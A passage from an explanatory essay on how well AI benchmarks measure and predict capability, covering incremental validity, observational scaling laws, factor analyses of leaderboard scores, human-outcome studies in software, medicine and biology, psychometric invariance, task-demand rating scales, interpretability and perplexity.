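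Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores correlate with an outside criterion, such as success with the emails. The company could check it by having twenty AI models answer the same sample of emails and calculating the correlation between their success and their benchmark scores.

A high correlation is less useful if the company already had information that predicts the outcome just as well. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended that testers also check incremental validity, which is how much a test improves a prediction based on what they already know. Suppose that success with emails correlates at 0.7 with an AI model's average score on many benchmarks and at 0.6 with its score on a new reasoning benchmark, and that the average and the new score correlate at 0.8. The share of the variance in success that the two explain together is

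R² = (0.7² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.494.

The average alone explains 0.7² = 49.0% of the variance. The new benchmark explains 36% on its own, which is respectable criterion validity, but adding it to the average raises the variance explained by less than half a percentage point.

### Forecasts from a few components

The best-known attempt to predict in this way across many AI models is Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Scaling laws based on training computation work within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes. But most families have only a few models, and models from different families perform differently after the same amount of training computation.

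Ruan and colleagues therefore put benchmark scores between computation and performance. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 77 base models from 21 families, on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. If S is an AI model's position on these three components and C its training computation, then within each family

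S ≈ θ log C + ν,

where θ and ν differ from family to family. The fit for the first component was close (R² above 0.9). A second equation, the same for all families, predicts accuracy on a new task:

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S + α),

where β · S is a weighted sum of the three components and σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. Because the second equation needs only benchmark scores, it also works for AI models whose developers keep their training computation secret.

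The researchers fitted the equations to weaker AI models and tested them on stronger ones. Other researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly once models reached a certain size. Using the components, the researchers forecast this rise in performance from models that still did poorly, and their forecasts were more accurate than those based on computation alone. They also forecast GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents from the results of much weaker models, although few models were strong enough to test these forecasts. In May 2024 they published forecasts for models that did not yet exist. By September they had checked them on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and reported that the forecasts remained quite accurate.

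Ruan and colleagues call their three components general, reasoning and programming capability, but any rotation of the components would give the same predictions, so the forecasts do not depend on those names or on finding the right axes.

### Release date as a confound

Newer AI models tend to do better on almost every benchmark, so release date is a confound, a third variable that makes two others rise together. A benchmark can therefore look like a good predictor when release date alone would have predicted nearly as well.

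*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much of the agreement between benchmarks is associated with model release date, and whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, add information that the other benchmarks don't provide. The data come from the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis on July 6, 2026. Of 548 configurations, each an AI model at one reasoning setting, 421 had enough scores to include. The main results use the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

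Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic. In GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks on a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking have AI agents serve simulated customers. The other eight cover subjects such as science, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before capturing the data. The gap was only 59 minutes according to the computer's own file record, and Zhu deposited the plan publicly afterwards, so the evidence for this order is weaker than a registry record would be. However, Zhu reports the failed hypotheses as failures.

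The first hypothesis was that one factor would dominate, and it did. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first held 74.5% of the variance they shared. The second hypothesis had two parts. The dominant factor was supposed to follow release date, which it did (R² = 0.505), and removing the effect of date was supposed to lower the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. To remove it, Zhu fitted a straight line for each benchmark,

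z = b₀ + b₁d + r,

where z is the score and d the release date, and repeated the factor analysis on r, the part of the score that the date does not explain. Kearns had done the same kind of thing with model size. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, so this part narrowly failed. The threshold matters less than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per AI model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

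Zhu does not dismiss the effect of date as error, because it includes real progress. Whether to remove it depends on the decision being made. The rise in scores over the years doesn't help someone choose between two AI models released in the same month, so a correlation that comes mostly from that rise will overstate how useful a benchmark is to them.

### Two tests with different answers

The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form a factor of their own after the adjustment for date. Parallel analysis kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks, so the hypothesis failed. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loaded on that factor at 0.69, which was higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks. The factor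 would therefore be hard to interpret as economic capability even if parallel analysis had supported keeping it.

To test the fourth hypothesis, which concerned prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For each prediction, Zhu derived the factors and the equation only from other configurations, so the scores being predicted could not influence them. The table gives the share of the variance in the hidden scores that each kind of information explained.

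| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and size | 46% |
| Mean score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor only | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and details of the AI model | 80% |

Zhu compares the three factors with the plain mean, which is harder to beat than the first factor alone. The average squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with the mean (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Each benchmark has a variance of 1 on this scale, so the factors explained about 3.7 percentage points more of the variance. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth, τ²-Bench.

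These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the result reversed, and the three factors did worse than the mean by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, such as whether the first factor is above zero. One likely reason is that a tree has to estimate an AI model's overall level from splits on three separate factors, which is difficult with 96 rows. Ridge regression is a sensible choice because it had the lowest error with either kind of information, but the plan had not specified a method.

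Under ridge regression, the prediction test showed useful structure beyond a single index, while parallel analysis supported only one factor. Both results can be correct, because the tests have different criteria. For a table of this size, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if that factor's eigenvalue exceeds 1.57, and it was 0.91. The prediction test requires only that additional information reduce the error consistently, even by a small amount.

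An invented example shows how both answers can be right. Suppose that all twelve benchmarks have a loading of 0.88 on general ability, and that six have a loading of 0.25 on a second dimension and the other six −0.25. The second eigenvalue is then

12 × 0.25² + (1 − 0.88² − 0.25²) = 0.91,

the same as Zhu's, so parallel analysis would miss the second dimension. Yet it is there. The mean of eleven benchmarks explains about 75% of the variance in the twelfth, and the best weighted sum of the eleven explains about 81%.

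Zhu's result also does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special. Three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by 0.048 on average, slightly more than for the economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have better tested whether the rest of the leaderboard can replace them.

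Zhu recommends that the makers of a new benchmark run both tests, and concludes that a benchmark that passes both adds a construct. This conclusion is too strong, because a shared answer format could also produce a separate factor that improves predictions. The tests can also wrongly reject a benchmark for a capability that nothing else on the leaderboard measures, since its scores would be impossible to predict from the others and it could not form a factor with them. Zhu acknowledges that such a benchmark would need a criterion from outside the leaderboard.

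### Outcomes outside the benchmarks

One such criterion is whether the people who run a software project would accept an AI model's work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each one.

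The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them, so the criterion is itself noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even then, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

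A benchmark with a gap like this can still be a useful predictor. If maintainers always accepted half of what passed, a manager could halve the score. But the right correction may vary. GPT-5's code was clearly lower in quality than the code from the Anthropic models in the study, so the same correction may leave GPT-5's score too high. There was also weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores. The newest AI model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the models had a chance to revise its work after criticism, as a human programmer would. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

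The relation is weaker still when the outcome depends on people using the AI model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three AI models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, a lower rate than the group without them managed.

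The researchers also gave the AI models 236 medical examination questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with their help, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often did not include it in their answer.

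When another AI model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its results across the different medical problems were unrelated to those of real people. The study tested only three AI models, so it cannot show whether better ones help people more. But examination scores were a poor guide to which medical problems people would get right. *ChatBench* (2025) reports a similar result for ordinary benchmark questions, where an AI model's own accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.26 with how much it improved people's answers.

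Results in biology also depended on the criterion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Because so few people finished, the data are compatible with AI models more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters. Those with AI models also tended to get further through the steps. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI models did not help, but it is a reason not to infer laboratory success from benchmark scores.

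Benchmarks can also understate what AI models achieve in use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising as AI models generated more text, up to 50 million tokens. Most tests stop them much earlier.

### Where the predictions run out

A pragmatist can accept all of this and still recommend collecting better criteria and fitting new equations, which works as long as the next AI model and task resemble those already in the data. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested both conditions for benchmarks of common sense. They ran 23 AI models from six families on four well-known benchmarks and on eight other tasks that also require unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm. They then predicted each family's results on these tasks from the results of the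 other five.

Adding the commonsense scores to model size and three unrelated benchmarks greatly improved predictions for two tasks. R² rose from −0.28 to 0.48 on a task about characters with mistaken beliefs, and from 0.04 to 0.45 on one about physically plausible events. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. For sarcasm and for another task about social situations, R² stayed negative whatever the researchers added. Each task had only 31 to about 200 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

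A benchmark's name did not indicate which tasks it would predict well. Across all the pairs, benchmarks and tasks from matching areas, such as a benchmark of social common sense and a social task, correlated less than those from different areas. Better questions did not guarantee better predictions either. WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the task about mistaken beliefs, while a paraphrased version meant to fix its weaknesses had a correlation of only 0.35.

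Gevers and Daelemans suggest that the two predictable tasks resemble the benchmarks more closely, since both involve choosing the option that fits a described situation. That is a small theory of what the tasks require. Someone could test it by predicting, before seeing any results, which other tasks' results can be forecast from the benchmarks. Without such a theory, an evaluator can find out whether a forecast is accurate only by collecting the results that the forecast was supposed to make unnecessary.

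New kinds of AI models raise the same difficulty. Ruan and colleagues checked their published forecasts only on models that came out before the first reasoning models. A forecaster can refit the equations once enough reasoning models have results on the criterion, but a hospital that must decide about the first one cannot wait for that. Collecting outcomes from people is also slow. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

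It is quicker to use another benchmark as the criterion, as Ruan and colleagues, Zhu, and Gevers and Daelemans all did. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports that its benchmarks for particular occupations have an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. GDPval is closer to paid work than an examination is, but it is still a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose that GDPval in turn had a correlation of 0.67 with how useful AI models are to employers in an occupation. The correlation between the occupational benchmark and usefulness could then lie anywhere between

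0.67² − (1 − 0.67²) = −0.10

and 1. Two fairly strong links do not even guarantee that the benchmark and usefulness rise together. To find out where in that range the correlation lies, someone would have to give the AI models to employers and record what happens.

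## Where could an independent theory of capability come from?

An equation fitted to past results is little help in predicting performance when the AI model or task is of a new kind. A theory of the capability might help more, because researchers could use it to predict which tasks a model should manage before testing it. To be independent, the theory has to rest on something other than benchmark scores. Researchers have looked for such a theory in the psychology of human abilities, the tasks themselves, the inner workings of AI models, and the mathematics of how models learn to predict text.

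### A map of human abilities

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben would use as a starting network, arranges human abilities on three levels. The bottom level has narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a sequence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts their number at over 80. The middle level groups them into broad abilities, of which the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16, including reasoning, short-term memory and smell. The top level is a general factor, which represents the tendency of people who do well in one broad ability to do well in the others.

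Psychologists derived this map mainly from a century of factor analyses of people's test scores, so it is independent of AI models' scores but not of test scores in general. Thomson's overlapping skills could explain its general factor too. Some of its parts have further support. For example, psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and it took decades of studies to show that the two are connected but distinct.

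*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into a scoring scheme. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The scheme leaves out physical abilities and tests ten broad mental ones, each worth 10% of the total. To test working memory, for instance, an evaluator can show an AI model a few nonsense words and ask for them in alphabetical order. To test long-term memory storage, the evaluator can ask the model what the two of them discussed yesterday.

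GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got all ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven for reasoning and four for working memory, but none for storing long-term memories. A mathematics benchmark would not have revealed that gap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that users often work around it by putting everything the model needs to know into each new conversation, which can make the model seem more complete than it is.

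Nobody drew up the theory's list of abilities with AI models in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this an advantage of the scheme, because evaluators cannot quietly drop an ability after an AI model does badly at it. But the paper distinguishes the theory's origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, which people made for AI.

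Those decisions affect the total. If long-term storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because a strong ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero on long-term storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory can't show how to combine the scores, because it describes how abilities vary among people, not how much each one contributes to being generally intelligent.

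### Does a human test measure the same thing in an AI model?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against this approach in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the scores may mean something else, or nothing, outside that population.

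The property that would justify moving a test from one population to another is called measurement invariance. A test has it if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X is the score on an item, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of that trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. In words, those with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem about cricket would lack this property if English children did better on it than American children who were equally good at arithmetic.

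Researchers usually check by fitting the equation

X = α + λξ + ε

in each group and comparing the results. If the loading λ differs, a given increase in the trait changes the score by different amounts in the two groups. Matching equations would not prove that people and AI models share the trait, but without a match there is no basis for comparing their scores.

Sühr and colleagues tried this with a personality test of 60 statements, which they gave to GPT-4 a hundred times. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the statement and 6% in GPT-4's. They had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

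This demonstration uses one old AI model and concerns personality, not ability. It also treats a hundred runs of that model as a hundred people, although the runs differ only through randomness in text generation and the earlier answers that result from it. A better comparison would use many AI models, but Sühr and colleagues note that nobody has established what counts as a representative sample of them.

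Their example does show why similar averages are poor evidence. Personality tests include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring for the second. An AI model that answers "agree a little" to both gets 4 out of 5 for the first and 2 for the second. Its average of 3 is close to a typical person's, even though it gave the same answer to opposite statements.

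For abilities, the nearest thing to a test of invariance is Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to fit the Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories to AI models' scores. Haznitrama and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from clinical tests they adapted for AI models. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. On the hard picture version, eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, while people who could see a record of their moves scored about 0.98. The AI models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on that version. Adding a written description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

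People therefore lost points on this "working memory" test mainly because they forgot, and AI models because they had trouble using information in front of them, so a low score has a different explanation in each case. On the pattern-completion puzzles, people got about 81% right with pictures and only 43–44% with symbols in text, whereas AI models did better with text. If the puzzles measured abstract reasoning in the same way in both groups, the same version should be easier for both. The human samples were tiny (nine people for the text puzzles), and the picture figure comes from a different study, but the gap between people's two scores is large.

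Invariance can also fail between AI models. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. If extra training on law raises a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points in law and lowers it by 30 in chemistry, the model answers about 176 more law questions correctly and about 91 fewer chemistry questions. Its overall score rises, but it would be odd to conclude that its general intelligence has risen.

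Evaluators can still give human tests to AI models to find out whether they can do the tasks, such as putting nonsense words in order. Invariance matters when someone infers from a good score that the model has a good working memory and expects it to behave like a person who has one. Sühr and colleagues would rather develop constructs for the ways AI models differ. Such constructs might fit better, but people would have to learn what they mean, whereas they already have expectations about "reasoning" and "memory".

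### Rating the tasks before testing the AI models

A theory could also start from what a task requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five concern areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with examples for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

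GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. The researchers then tested 15 AI models on the questions. To measure a model's ability on a scale, they used only questions whose demands were at least as high on that scale as on any other, plotted the model's success rate at each level of demand, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

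Difficulty here comes from the ratings, so one AI model's ability doesn't depend on the other models. In item response theory, difficulty comes from the answers of a group of AI models and can shift when the group changes. A model's ability here also depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would push its score below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

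The ratings also showed that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning requires considerable knowledge and several other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, named after the annotated set of questions, reports that the same AI model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another with higher demands. Such differences in demands explain some of the apparent conflict between studies of whether AI models can reason.

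Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each AI model to predict whether the model would answer new questions correctly. The program's only inputs were the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the AI model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They compared the program with an AI model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

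| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings helped most on the least familiar questions, as we would hope from a theory. The drop to 0.75 shows that they still miss a good deal, especially for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for models like GPT-4o, but that figure seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. For example, o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

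### Are the ratings independent?

GPT-4o rated the questions without using any AI model's results, so in that respect the ratings are independent of scores. But GPT-4o was one of the 15 AI models tested, and it might have rated questions as demanding because it found them hard. If so, the ratings should predict its success unusually well. GPT-4o did have the highest AUROC for familiar tasks, at 0.88, but Llama 3.1 405B, which did not rate any questions, had 0.87. Any such effect therefore seems small, unless the two AI models find the same questions hard.

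Five people also rated a sample of questions. They agreed fairly well with one another, and the ratings they settled on after discussion had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the scales as people would, but weaker evidence that the scales describe what AI models need to answer the questions, because GPT-4o learned from human writing and may share people's ideas about which questions are demanding. Any such bias carries over to work that reuses the method, such as *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 scales and ratings by GPT-4o.

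Researchers also disagree about which scales to include. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed because they consider them uninformative for AI models, while Hendrycks and colleagues give each of them a tenth of the total. Predictive success may not settle the disagreement, since six of the ADeLe scales predicted almost as well as the full set, and the ADeLe team has since written that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as someone builds predictive models on top. If several lists predict about equally well, good predictions can't show that any one of them divides capabilities correctly.

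Changing the tasks would be a stricter test. If an AI model fails a question because it demands too much logical reasoning, the model should succeed when the question is rewritten to demand less and its other ratings stay the same. Lowering a demand that the model already meets should make little difference. The scales make both predictions possible, and either could be false.

### Looking inside AI models

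Ratings describe what a task seems to need, but an AI model may solve it in some other way. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside AI models, and can change those calculations to see how the answers are affected, which is the kind of evidence that Borsboom's causal account of validity requires.

Some of the components researchers have found serve several tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers describe a component of Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the AI model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active both in plain sums and when the model works out the year a journal published a certain volume. The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which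 shows that the representation was one of the causes of the answer.

These are small parts of what people mean by reasoning, as Freiesleben noted of such results in general. Nobody has yet found a component of an AI model that could be called its reasoning ability.

To test whether a component of an AI model underlies reasoning, researchers could identify it using number sequences and then weaken it. If it does underlie reasoning, the model should also get worse at legal arguments and planning a timetable, but not at recalling capital cities. If the model gets worse at everything, the researchers may only have damaged its ability to read. Strengthening the component should have the opposite effect. Borsboom's account also requires that differences in the capability cause differences in scores. The researchers would therefore have to find a corresponding component in several models and show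 that making it equally effective in all of them narrows the gaps between their scores.

The opposite result would also be informative. If a model used separate components for sequences, legal arguments and timetables, an average of its reasoning scores would summarize several skills, much as in Thomson's model.

Training experiments can address the same question without a map of the components. Researchers could train some copies of an AI model on logic puzzles and others on an equal amount of something else, then compare them on reasoning tasks that neither group has practised. The existing evidence comes from less controlled comparisons. Zhou and colleagues found that AI models trained to reason step by step did better in logic and mathematics, and also in modelling other minds, but only about 300 of their questions tested that last ability. Their step-by-step models were OpenAI's and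 versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They tested no Qwen model without that training, so they couldn't isolate its effect.

Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to an experiment by switching off written reasoning in AI models that allow it. Scores on the multiple-choice text version of the pattern puzzles rose, but scores did not change consistently when the models wrote their own answers or were given pictures. The researchers suggest that long reasoning made the wrong options more distracting. Some models had also reasoned until they reached their output limit, which would lower scores for a reason unrelated to the puzzles. Writing out steps is therefore not the same as the ability the puzzles are supposed to measure.

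### Predicting text

The most regular quantity in the study of language models is how well they predict text. During its initial training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text of n tokens is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If an AI model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

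In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and parameters over many orders of magnitude. They estimated an exponent of about 0.05 for computation, which means that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Benchmark scores also follow scaling laws, but measuring loss requires no answer key or list of abilities. Of the quantities in this field, loss comes closest to the kind that physicists could tie to temperature.

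A theory of capability based on loss would need a law that relates loss to particular capabilities, and that law is missing. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens includes the answers to ten sums, each one token long. One AI model learns to do the sums and raises the probability of each answer from 1% to almost 100%, which reduces its total loss by 10 × ln 100, or about 46. Another learns nothing about sums but gives each of the other 990 tokens a probability about 5% higher than before, for about the same reduction. If the two models started with the same loss, they still have about the same perplexity, although only the first has learned to do the sums.

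Across many AI models, those that predict text better also tend to perform better. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, however, this link was much weaker for models trained to follow instructions than for base models. Later training apparently changes what a model can do in ways that its predictions of ordinary text do not reflect.

Developers can calculate perplexity without first agreeing on what reasoning or intelligence is. But as a measure of general capability, it can miss improvements from reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity may differ considerably in what they can do.

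Perplexity remains a sound measure of how well an AI model predicts a text that was not in its training data. Researchers could find out how much it misses about other capabilities by taking models with equal perplexity on the same unpublished text, some with extensive reinforcement learning and some without, and comparing how often they succeed at long programming tasks.
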